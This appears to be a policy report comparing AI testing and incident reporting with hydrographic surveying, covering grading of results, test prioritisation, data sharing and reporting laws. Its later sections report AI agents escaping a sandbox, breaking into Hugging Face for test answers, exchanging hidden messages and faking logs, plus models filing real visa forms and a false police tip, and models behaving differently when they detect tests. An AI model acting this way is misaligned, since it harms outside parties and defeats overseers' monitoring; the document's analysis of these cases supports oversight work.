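The table below sketches such a label. It is an illustration only, and the thresholds are invented to show how a scheme might work.

| Grade | 95% margin | Test questions | Set-up | Model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 points or less | Never published, and checked for leaks | Several, including one that a second team designed | Exact version, still available for retesting |
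| B | 6 points or less | Never published | One, developed with serious effort | Exact version |
| C | 10 points or less | Published | One, basic | Product name only |
| U | Not given | Unknown | Not described | Unclear |

A result would receive its lowest grade from any column, just as a survey must meet every requirement of an order to qualify for it. A score of 80% on 500 published tasks would get a C despite its margin of 3.5 points. The best score on DualChem, the chemistry benchmark from Scale AI and CAISSI, was about 67% on 600 unpublished questions. That score has a margin of nearly 4 points and would get a B at most.

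S-44 allows different orders in different parts of one survey, and an AI report could likewise carry different grades for different subjects. If a tester had studied a model's hacking ability thoroughly but its knowledge of biology only briefly, a single grade for the whole model would hide that difference.

Somebody other than the developer should assign the grade, for the same reason that S-44 leaves the decision to the responsible authority. Testers may also do just enough to reach a threshold, and readers can't see from a letter grade why a result fell short. Publishing the entries behind the grade would largely address both problems. A hospital that cares mainly about leaked questions could then ignore the other columns.

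### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a rock stays where it is when a survey ship passes over it. This is a serious objection to the whole comparison. The International AI Safety Report, written by an international panel of experts, concluded in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. Models can notice the difference because test scenarios are often tidier than real life and tend to contain an unusual number of temptations.

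If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a larger test gives a more precise measurement of how it behaves when tested, not how it behaves in use. S-44 doesn't cover this problem because hydrographers never needed it to, and the table of grades doesn't cover it either. A result with a tiny margin of error and secret questions could earn an A and still be badly misleading.

The possibility that a model knows it is being tested weakens some findings more than others. A finding that a model has a dangerous ability still holds, because a model that writes a working attack on a computer during a test can write one, whether or not it recognised the test. Reassuring findings are less secure, since a model might hide an ability or follow rules during the test that it would break elsewhere. Findings about behaviour, such as whether a model lies or sabotages its work, are weakened most,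 because testers are trying to learn what the model does when it thinks nobody is checking.

Testers can estimate how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognising tests in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in some cases the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. This resembles calibrating an instrument, although nobody can be sure that the researchers found all the relevant activity. Testers can also build scenarios from records of real use, or compare test results with how the model behaves after release. The last approach needs better methods than anyone has yet. NIST's 2026 review of monitoring after release, NIST AI 800-4, is largely about the challenges.

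For now, a grading scheme should give no better than a C to any reassuring result about a model's behaviour unless the testers checked whether the model recognised the test and reported what they found. The hydrographic practice of stating quality still helps under that rule, but without it the practice could do harm by putting an official-looking grade on a result that the model had influenced.

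### How quickly results go out of date

The other main objection is that AI results last only months, while surveys last for decades. The Queen Elizabeth 2 was using soundings that were 53 years old. AI did move quickly in 2026. CAISI's published assessment of GLM-5.2 was four weeks old when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and by 17 September CAISI was calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

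The assessment of GLM-5.2 was still true, though, because the released file had not changed, but fewer people needed to know about it. Comparisons such as "most cyber-capable" go out of date fastest, because any new release can overturn them. A finding that a certain file can help to develop cyberattacks remains useful for as long as anyone uses the file. Better tools may later draw more out of an old model than its first testers did, so the measured ability is best read as a minimum.

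When the IHO asked its members to approve the current S-44, Bangladesh supported it but complained that rigid standards suit the Ganges delta poorly, because sandbanks there move frequently and nobody can fix in advance how often to survey them. The chair of the working group and the IHO secretariat replied, in the IHO's *Adoption of Edition 6.2.0 of S-44* (2025), that this was more a problem for the standards of the final product than for those of the survey. If a sandbank moves three days after a surveyor measures it to within half a metre, the measurement was still a good one, but the chart made from it is now dangerous.

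The same distinction works for AI. A grade would describe the quality of the measurement when it was made, and a separate review date would mark when readers should stop relying on it. For a model that runs on the developer's own computers, the review date should be the next change to the model, so the developer would have to announce its changes. For an open-weight file, the tester could let the findings about the file stand and set a review date only for comparisons with other models.

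An office that labels its results with dates and version numbers still has to pay for retesting. An office that surveys a rocky coast can spread the cost over fifty years of use, while one that tests AI models has to expect many of its customers to want a new result within a few months. This makes AI testing more like surveying the Ganges delta, where the channels keep shifting, than surveying the coast of Massachusetts.

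## Choosing what to survey and gathering data from others

No hydrographic office can survey all its waters, let alone resurvey them every time a sandbank moves. US waters cover about 3.4 million square nautical miles, and in the mid-2010s NOAA surveyed about 3,000 a year. At that pace, one complete survey would take more than 1,100 years. NOAA accepts that complete coverage is infeasible, so it has to choose where to send its ships, and it also collects depths measured by others.

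### Ranking unsurveyed waters

In 1994 NOAA judged about 500,000 square nautical miles of water significant for navigation. It marked 43,000 of them as critical, for reasons such as heavy traffic, dangerous cargoes or many requests for a survey. It sorted much of the rest into five classes by how heavily ships used each area and when surveyors had last been there. This account comes from GAO's *Hydrographic Surveying* (2017), a report by Congress's auditors.

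Fixed classes are easy to apply but give odd results near the cutoffs. Under the rules in NOAA's *Regional Graphics with Priority Classifications* (2007), shallow water with heavy tanker traffic belonged in the top class if it was last surveyed in 1939, but only in the third if it was last surveyed in 1941. The rules also didn't account for the cost of a survey.

The National Academies' *Principles of Benefit-Cost Analysis Applied to Surveys*, an appendix to a 1990s report on American charting, proposed treating each survey as an investment. Under this method, the survey office estimates the value society would get from an area with and without a new survey, and the difference is the survey's benefit. Much of that benefit comes from preventing groundings. The cost includes processing the data and making the chart, because sailors gain little until the chart is published. The office ranks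 surveys by the ratio of benefit to cost, funds them in that order until the money runs out, and repeats the exercise a year later with new information.

The figures below are invented, to show how this works for two areas.

| | Area A: sandy approach to a busy port | Area B: rocky passage used by cruise ships |
|---|---|---|
| Ship passages a year | 4,000 | 300 |
| Age of the last survey | 15 years | 90 years |
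| Chance of grounding per passage, old chart | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of grounding per passage, new chart | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average damage from a grounding | $5 million | $40 million |
| Damage avoided each year | $150,000 | $1.08 million |
| Cost of survey and chart | $500,000 | $2 million |
| Three years' benefit ÷ cost | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Area B comes first although it has less than a tenth of the traffic and costs four times as much to survey. But this ranking depends heavily on the chance of grounding in Area B with the old chart, which nobody knows well. If that chance is 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, Area B's ratio falls to 0.7 and Area A comes first.

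The three-year limit follows the National Academies' suggestion to count only near-term benefits, which avoids arguments about how much to discount later ones. It also treats a survey of shifting sand as though it lasted as long as one of rock. The National Academies conceded their method might not change NOAA's priorities much, but thought the people who set budgets would find it less arbitrary.

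NOAA later built something different, which it calls the hydrographic health model. In simplified form:

need = risk × (desired survey quality − present survey quality)

NOAA describes the risk as covering both how likely an accident is (traffic, known hazards, past groundings) and how bad it would be (distance from rescuers, nearby reefs). Present quality falls as a survey ages, and faster where storms and currents change the bottom.

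Suppose that a complete modern survey scores 100. Area A had one 15 years ago and has lost 4% of its quality each year since, so it now scores 54. Area B's survey scored only 40 when it was new, but rock hardly changes, so it has lost just 0.2% a year and still scores 33 after 90 years. If the office wants 100 in Area A and 80 in Area B, the gaps are nearly equal, at 46 and 47, and the order depends on risk. Multiplying the gaps by risk ratings of 8 for Area A and 15 for Area B gives needs of 368 and 705, so Area B is first again. If the office surveyed both areas completely, Area A would be back at 54 after 15 years, while Area B would still be at 97.

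The health model doesn't require a price for every accident, but someone still has to choose the risk ratings. Its formula also leaves out the cost of surveying, and NOAA considers its budget and ships at a separate stage. An office that surveyed the neediest area first could spend its whole budget there when two cheaper surveys would have prevented more damage.

According to GAO, NOAA replaced its 1994 system because new ports had opened, ships had deeper draughts, and the old system focused on tankers and container ships at the expense of fishing boats and yachts. NOAA could also now see where vessels actually went, using the position signals that many of them broadcast. It started using the model in 2017.

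### How much of the seabed is mapped

Seabed 2030, a project that the Nippon Foundation runs with an international ocean-mapping programme, aims to map the whole ocean floor by 2030. When it started in 2017, surveys of an adequate standard covered 6% of the ocean (Seabed 2030, 2022). By 20 April 2026 they covered 28.7%, or about 104 million square kilometres (Seabed 2030, 2026). The project had added almost five million square kilometres in a year, and at that rate it would finish in the late 2070s.

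IHO (2026) reports that the unmapped 71% is mostly in places where few ships have wanted to go, and that all the main shipping routes are well charted. But a mapped area isn't necessarily safe. NOAA's *U.S. continues to close mapping gaps* (2026) counts 44% of American waters as unmapped at a resolution of 100 metres, and a map that coarse can easily miss a rock like the ones the Queen Elizabeth 2 hit. The total unmapped area is a poor measure of danger unless it is weighted by traffic and hazard.

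Some of the year's growth came from data that organisations already had but had not shared. Obtaining an existing survey is usually much cheaper than sending a ship to do a new one.

### Maury's exchange

In 1842 Lieutenant Matthew Fontaine Maury took charge of the US Navy's Depot of Charts and Instruments. He realised that the daily records of winds and courses in ships' logbooks could show captains what weather to expect on a route. That year the Navy asked American merchant captains to send in whatever they had learned about navigation. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, none replied until 1851.

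Maury started with the Navy's own logs instead. By 1847 his staff had tabulated the winds and currents between the North Atlantic and the equator. Ships bound for Rio de Janeiro at the time sailed most of the way to Africa before turning back towards Brazil, but Maury's tables showed enough wind for a much more direct course. Captain Jackson of the W.H.D.C. Wright tried it with a cargo of flour and reached Rio from Virginia in February 1848 after 38 days, compared with an average of about 55.

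Thousands of ships began keeping logs for Maury because his office gave them charts and sailing directions in return. A conference in Brussels in 1853 spread the practice to other countries.

The reported savings may overstate the charts' effect. *Impacts of Maury's Navigation Charts on Sailing Time, 1850s* (Rodrigue) gives passages from New York to San Francisco as 180 days before the charts and 133 after, and to Rio as 55 before and 23 after. But the Rio figures compare an average with the 1853 time of an exceptionally fast ship, the Phantom. Faster clipper ships also shortened voyages in these years, according to the Naval Institute's history. Jackson's 17-day saving is better evidence for the route, although it was one voyage and he may have had lucky winds. New York businessmen, who could estimate what a shorter voyage was worth, gave Maury a set of plate and $5,000.

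The exchange ended in 1861, when Maury joined the Confederate Navy. His charts stopped appearing and American ships stopped keeping the logs. The Hydrographic Office did not begin analysing a new series of logs until the 1870s.

### Depths from passing ships

SOLAS now requires commercial ships to carry echo-sounders and satellite positioning, so they measure depths all day, even if no one records them. A small device called a data logger can do so. Depth data that vessels collect during ordinary voyages and pass on is called crowdsourced bathymetry. The IHO publishes guidance on it (IHO 2022), and NOAA hosts the IHO's archive in Colorado.

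The archive can't deal with every skipper separately, so it works mostly through "trusted nodes", organisations that collect data from many vessels. To become one, an organisation sends a test file, signs an agreement of about five pages, and receives a security token for its uploads (Shoemaker 2026, *IHO DCDB Trusted Nodes*). The nodes include makers of navigation software, a firm that supplies voyage recorders to Carnival's cruise ships, and James Cook University in Australia, which gave cheap loggers to about ten volunteer vessels along the Great Barrier Reef.

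The IHO prefers raw readings, along with a description of the ship and its equipment. If an echo-sounder sits 3 m below the waterline and nobody has corrected for it, every depth will be 3 m too shallow. A user who knows the offset can correct the whole set in one step. If a volunteer had already corrected the readings without recording it, nobody could tell whether to correct them again. When a reading looks wrong, the archive asks the node, which can usually trace the vessel even if the public record hides its name.

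These depths aren't accurate enough for places where ships have little water under the keel, but they help to spot features missing from a chart and to check the depths already on it. Their coverage is uneven because most ships follow established routes, and the largest gaps are away from those routes.

Contributors get less in return than Maury's captains did. The data carry a licence that lets anyone use them without giving credit, so ships that send nothing benefit as much as those that send years of soundings. Seabed 2030 gives free loggers to organisations that will hand them out, help sailors install them and share the results. In March 2025 the IHO working group's strategy for recognition and incentives was still "under development", according to the *16th Meeting of the Crowdsourced Bathymetry Working Group and CSB Tools Workshop* (IHO, 2025).

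The archive also needs a coastal state's consent to publish depths that ships collect in that state's waters. Until the state consents, the archive stores the data without releasing it. In 2019 only 14 member states had given their support, according to a letter from the IHO's secretary-general, Jonas (2019). IHO (2021) describes a second letter, which pointed out that most vessels were gathering such data anyway and asked states to allow its publication. The archive was still filtering data this way in March 2026. Shoemaker's *IHO DCDB CSB Dashboards & Data Access* (2026) warns that some contributors who look inactive may have sent data that the archive has not published.

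Withholding readings protects states that regard their seabed as sensitive, but it puts sailors at some risk. If a withheld reading shows an unknown shoal, other ships won't learn of it from the archive, though the captain can still report it to the local hydrographic office. Storing the readings at least means that nobody has to repeat the voyage if the country later agrees to release them.

### Which AI models to test first

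The health model translates fairly well to AI. Traffic becomes the number of people who use an AI model and the systems they connect it to, hazard becomes the harm it could do, and the age of the last survey becomes the number of changes since the last good test. Present quality drops sharply when a developer replaces the AI model. By these measures, a heavily used model that has just had a major update should be tested before an obscure one that hasn't changed.

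CAISSI doesn't appear to have published a ranking like this. Its choice of subjects follows from its national security remit. The World Internet Conference is an international body with a strong Chinese membership. Its *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) names crime and misuse, unreliable information, and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns, arguing that these already cause harm, whereas the triggers of a catastrophe remain poorly understood. It still recommends testing for dangerous abilities before release where the damage could be widespread and hard to undo.

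That is sensible, but it gives no way to divide a fixed budget between common harms and rare disasters. The same difficulty arises in Area B, where halving one uncertain probability reversed the order. Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differ by far more than a factor of two. A testing body could still publish its assumptions, so that critics can see which number led it to rank biological risks ahead of fraud.

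*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a ranking can change when it accounts for cost. More than 20 leaders in industry, government and research ranked work on AI security, once by importance and once by cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems ranked first for importance. An open collection of security guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked high on both lists, at second and sixth.

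These are opinions, not measured benefits, and some authors have a financial interest. Several work for Irregular, which sells security testing, and standards for such testing came second for cost-effectiveness. The authors disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

### Access by agreement

A survey ship can go to whichever area ranks first, at least in its own country's waters, but an AI tester needs the developer's cooperation to see a model before release. The American centre signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and said the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's directives.

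The agreements give the centre more than an ordinary customer gets. Developers often supply models with some or all of their safeguards removed, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would normally block. Specialists from other government departments can take part in the testing, some of which can happen in classified facilities.

Developers gain free expert testing, which is a good reason to take part. NIST reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both described specific security improvements they made after work by CAISI and UK AISI. This arrangement is closer to Maury's bargain than to crowdsourced bathymetry, because a company that stays out doesn't get its own model tested for faults.

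Voluntary access still distorts the ranking. The benefit-cost method ranks a survey higher when somebody else pays for part of it, because the survey then costs the office less. Similarly, a developer that offers early access and engineers lowers the cost of testing its model, but if a developer refuses, testers cannot examine its model before release, whatever their budget. The testers may then spend their time on the most cooperative companies, which may also be the most careful. The centre can test open-weight models after release without the developer's cooperation, which is probably one reason they dominate its published assessments.

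Maury began with logs that the government already controlled. Government purchasing offers a similar starting point for AI. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the main federal buying agency, to support evaluations when the government acquires AI systems. A company that wants a large federal contract has a commercial reason to give testers access. Purchasing wouldn't provide access to models from developers that don't sell to the government, or to models that a developer uses only internally.

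### Shared safety datasets

Safety datasets depend on contributors too. UK AISI and its partners maintain Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests that run on the institute's free software. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and university researchers released HarmBench, a list of 510 harmful behaviours, in 2024. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, which tests chatbots in twelve categories of hazard. MLCommons publishes some prompts for practice and keeps others secret for scoring.

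Logs of AI agents at work are scarcer because they are longer, take more effort to label and often contain private material. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, released MALT, a set of logs in which reviewers had marked behaviour such as cheating on a task. Most released logs come from tests, and the developers hold far more from real use.

WildChat comes closest to Maury's exchange. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, and several universities offered people free use of OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish their conversations, and collected about a million. As with data from passing ships, the coverage depended on who took part, and people willing to publish their conversations in return for a free chatbot may not resemble a hospital's staff or a bank's customers.

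A company has less to gain from sharing. Its logs might help a competitor, embarrass the company or expose its customers, and its rivals benefit equally once the data is public. A pool open only to contributors would restore the incentive that Maury used, but it would also shut out university researchers and small developers with no logs to offer. One compromise would be to give contributors the detailed records and the public a summary of the failures found in them.

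The trusted node is worth copying for agent logs. A non-profit could collect logs from several companies in one format, hide the companies' names, and ask the companies about records that made no sense. It would also need to record which model version, tools and instructions produced each log, just as a depth has to be recorded with the position of the echo-sounder. But it could not copy the IHO's practice of storing everything until permission to release it arrives, because a leak of private conversations could do a great deal of harm, whereas a leak of unreleased depths does little.

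### Testing on data the tester can't see

On 27 March 2026 CAISI announced a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for working with confidential data. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the two organizations will study how to evaluate AI systems when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay secret.

OpenMined's main tool, PySyft, lets researchers analyse information without seeing it. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 conversations between patients and an AI model, and an outside tester wants to know how often the model gave dangerous advice. The tester writes a program, tries it on made-up conversations in the same format, and sends it to the hospital. The hospital checks the program, runs it on its own computers, and sends back only the answer.

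An answer can still reveal information about an individual patient. If a tester learns that the model gave dangerous advice in 40 of 100 conversations, and in 39 of 99 when one patient's conversation is excluded, the tester knows that the model gave that patient dangerous advice. The hospital can refuse questions about small or overlapping groups, or add a little random error to each answer. Either precaution makes the results less precise, especially for rare failures, which are often what a safety tester is looking for.

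Remote testing also loses the main advantage of raw data, which is that people can spot errors in it. A hydrographer who can see the soundings may notice that a whole voyage is 3 m out, but a tester who never sees the conversations is less likely to notice that half of them are duplicates, or that a company has left out its worst week. A few vetted reviewers reading a random sample on the owner's premises would catch some of these errors, but they would need the full list of records to draw the sample from.

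## Collecting hazard reports and issuing corrections

When a crew finds that a chart is dangerously wrong, other ships need to know within hours. Hydrographic offices therefore handle these reports separately from routine depth readings, each of which is usually one among millions and not urgent.

### From a ship's report to a corrected chart

Suppose a cargo ship's echo-sounder shows 9 m of water where the chart gives 20 m. SOLAS requires the master to warn nearby ships and the authorities ashore of any direct danger to navigation, so the master radios the coastguard. An officer then fills in a hydrographic note with the position, the time, the chart in use, the echo-sounder reading and how the ship fixed its position. The hydrographic office needs the time to work out the height of the tide, which it subtracts from the measured depth.

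The first warning goes out by radio. An international service divides the world's seas into 21 areas, each with one country as coordinator. The coordinator broadcasts serious warnings by satellite. Shore stations send warnings for coastal waters over NAVTEX, and a receiver on the ship's bridge prints or displays them automatically. A warning may go out before anybody has confirmed a reported shoal, because an unnecessary detour does much less harm than a wreck.

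The office then checks the report. A dense school of fish can return an echo much like the seabed's, so staff compare the reading with the original survey, look for similar reports nearby and may ask the ship for its echo-sounder record. If they still can't tell whether the shoal exists, they can chart it with the label "Rep" (reported but not confirmed) or "ED" (existence doubtful). These labels let an office pass on a warning without vouching for it, but doubtful reports accumulate if nobody goes back to check them. In 1875 the Admiralty removed more than a hundred islands from its chart of the North Pacific after concluding that they didn't exist.

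Hydrographic offices then issue corrections as Notices to Mariners, which the Admiralty began publishing as a separate series in 1834. UKHO now publishes them weekly, several thousand a year, while New Zealand publishes them fortnightly and Canada monthly. Each notice gives the chart, the position and exactly what to insert, delete or move. It also gives the number of the chart's previous correction, so navigators can tell if they have missed one.

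For electronic charts, the office issues numbered update files, which a ship's display can install only in order. Ships have a legal duty to keep their charts up to date, so the crew must be able to prove they made each correction. On a paper chart, the officer writes the notice's number in the bottom margin, while an electronic display keeps its own log. An inspector who boards in port can check either record against the office's current list.

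The routine fails if a report stops partway. In 2010 the Clipper Adventurer hit a shoal that had been announced in a radio warning three years earlier, but no chart correction had followed.

### Why mariners report

Reporting takes a crew a few minutes. The hydrographic office decides whether the shoal is serious enough to count, so the ship's officer doesn't have to.

An officer can report a rock without admitting fault, because he didn't create the hazard. A captain whose ship hit the rock has more to lose by reporting it, but the hydrographic office needs only the position and depth, and a separate investigator looks into the accident. Each stretch of water also has one responsible office, so crews know where to send reports.

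When a crew reports a hazard, the hydrographic office corrects a chart that the crew and everyone else on that route will use. This gives people a reason to report, and it gives the office a reason to check each report properly, because marking a rock that doesn't exist inconveniences thousands of navigators.

This system depends on crews noticing hazards. A crew usually knows at once when its ship hits a rock, but an AI company may not know for months that one of its models has broken into somebody's computer.

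### How AI incident databases find their cases

The AI Incident Database builds its entries mainly from press articles and official statements, often submitted by people with no connection to the event. It groups reports of the same event under one number. The OECD's monitor also works from news reports, so an incident that no journalist hears of is likely to be missing from both.

News coverage can also arrive very late. In October 2024 a student stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zürich. The database added the case in September 2026, when coverage of his trial reported that he had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. The entry is a useful record, but it is hard to say what anyone should change because of it. The student also practised on beef from a butcher, and using a product to prepare an attack does not by itself make the product a hazard.

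Researchers have tried to make these records more useful by classifying them. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to read the reports and rate each incident in the database for 13 kinds of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The model agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. But MIT warns that the sample is biased because reporting is voluntary, and better classification can't correct that bias.

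### Why a count is not a rate

The database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, and its numbering had passed 1,690 by the following September. This doesn't show that AI became more dangerous, because the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = harm per use × amount of use × share of harm reported

The same change in the number of reports can occur whether harm per use is falling or rising. Suppose reports rise by half in a year while use of AI doubles. Harm per use has fallen by a quarter if the share of harms reported stayed the same, but it has risen by half if that share halved because journalists lost interest.

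*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters, using self-driving cars. California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total mileage every year. This provided a fairly complete record to compare with the 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. Co-author Sean McGregor works for the non-profit that runs the database, so the paper is partly a criticism of his own organisation's data.

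The two records hardly agreed. The database had between none and four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions, and the months with many of one were seldom the months with many of the other (the correlation was 0.12). The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", once using the database and once using the state's record. The results matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, that is

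(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.06

The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly level from late 2020 to late 2024, but incidents per million miles appeared to fall as the cars drove more. Abraham and colleagues therefore attribute the number of incidents to more driving rather than worse driving. They may be right, but the fall wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data are also compatible with no improvement.

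Most uses of AI have no record of how much they are used, comparable to mileage for cars. The researchers had to estimate the use of deepfakes (fake images or recordings of real people) from the popularity of eight free software projects. They also describe what happened after someone drew a strong conclusion from such data. In early 2026, a post on the database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

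Hydrographic offices don't have this problem because they don't use notices to measure how dangerous the sea is. A notice about one rock is useful even if nobody knows how many other rocks there are. An AI incident report could be useful in the same way if it describes a particular hazard well enough for someone else to avoid it. Rates matter when a government is deciding which hazards deserve the most money, and to calculate them it would need records of use like California's.

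### The Hugging Face breach

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a test OpenAI ran in the summer of 2026 to measure how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. OpenAI's researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

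About 1,200 agents found a message board where they left one another secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to the news site Mission Local. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible. The first report came from the victim, as it often does at sea, but Hugging Face had no equivalent of a hydrographic office to send it to.

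OpenAI then disclosed quite a lot about what the agents did, but the public learned little about what the company knew. OpenAI published a report on 26 August, and the non-profits METR and Redwood Research published theirs at about the same time. But Mission Local points out that OpenAI had limited the outside investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

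The breach was not an isolated event. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had misled the public about safety. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public.

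### What the law required OpenAI to report

In July 2025, only China and the European Union required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three American states have since passed laws. The table draws on *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) and on the EU's legal definition of a serious incident, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes.

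| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York (RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315), from the beginning of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents": death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | Without undue delay |

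California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold".

Arnold and Llerena had explained in July why it might not. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the breach caused nothing of the sort. The fourth has three conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

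- The model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- It does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The event shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

The breach probably met the second condition, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking, not their willingness to deceive it. Arnold and Llerena were unsure about deception, since nobody outside the company yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They thought the condition on catastrophe was the hardest to meet.

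Snow testified sixteen days before OpenAI published its full report. The outside investigation later found faked logs and secret messages, which are strong evidence of deception. The breach might still have fallen short of the catastrophic risk requirement, but the state said it didn't qualify before some of the most relevant evidence was public. Arnold and Llerena object more generally that the law makes a company's decision to report depend on information that the report itself should produce. By contrast, a ship's officer can report a shallow sounding without first proving that it is a rock.

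Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier bill of his, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. He was running for Congress at the time, which gave him a motive to say so. OpenAI opposed the earlier bill, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company now wants a stronger law.

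In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The breach didn't kill anyone or shut down a power station. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines aren't binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that this breach was reportable but future ones may not be.

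Fischer and Presta say the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began investigating. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that by early December the Commission was assessing replies from both companies, and that formal proceedings could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. One important advantage of the European law over California's was that a regulator received a report and could ask for more.

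### Visa forms and a false police tip

In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department in May and August. Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The State Department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

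Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a 72-hour deadline that started on discovery would have made little difference. Better monitoring might have shortened the delay.

Other companies knew about incidents but were slow to report them. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics website, and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised. Google took nearly two months to disclose that a Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test, and did so when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

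Because the public inbox has a known address, a captain can report a rock without searching a government website for the right contact.

### The American guidance and reporting process

After the visa disclosure, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. In mid-October it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the War Department, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. No federal law clearly requires companies to report such escapes, so it is uncertain what would happen to a company that refused.

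The next day NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices, from limiting what an agent can reach to notifying the government and sharing information publicly. It defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security. A near-miss is an event that stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

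This definition would cover both the Hugging Face breach and the visa forms, because it doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company. It would also cover actions unrelated to hacking, such as an unauthorised payment. Both are large improvements on the state laws.

It leaves out actions that an attacker induced by feeding the agent hidden instructions. The agencies have a sensible reason, since the cause and the remedy are different. But someone who discovers that an agent has emptied a bank account may not know for weeks whether an attacker was involved. The reporting form should accept both kinds and let the agencies sort them later, just as a hydrographic office accepts a report of an unknown obstruction without asking whether it is a rock or a wreck.

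The guidance mostly addresses the companies that run the agents, but it also tells developers to coordinate with affected parties and to set up channels through which outsiders can report incidents. Parnes (2026) complains in an opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. That is somewhat harsh given these provisions, but Hugging Face would have had to work out whose agents had attacked it before it could use such a channel.

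A shared government address for reports would solve that problem, but the United States is still some way from having one. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 people in May, lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities among its areas for future work. A developer may soon have to report one serious incident to three states, the EU, the White House's process and the victim. California's law offers a partial remedy because the state's emergency office may designate federal rules as equivalent, though those rules would first have to exist.

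### GovAI's proposals

The most detailed plan for repairing the reporting laws comes from a think tank, in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which appeared in September. It makes seven recommendations to governments:

1. Require reports of near-misses as well as incidents.
2. Include incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigation of the most serious cases.
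4. Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is running it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
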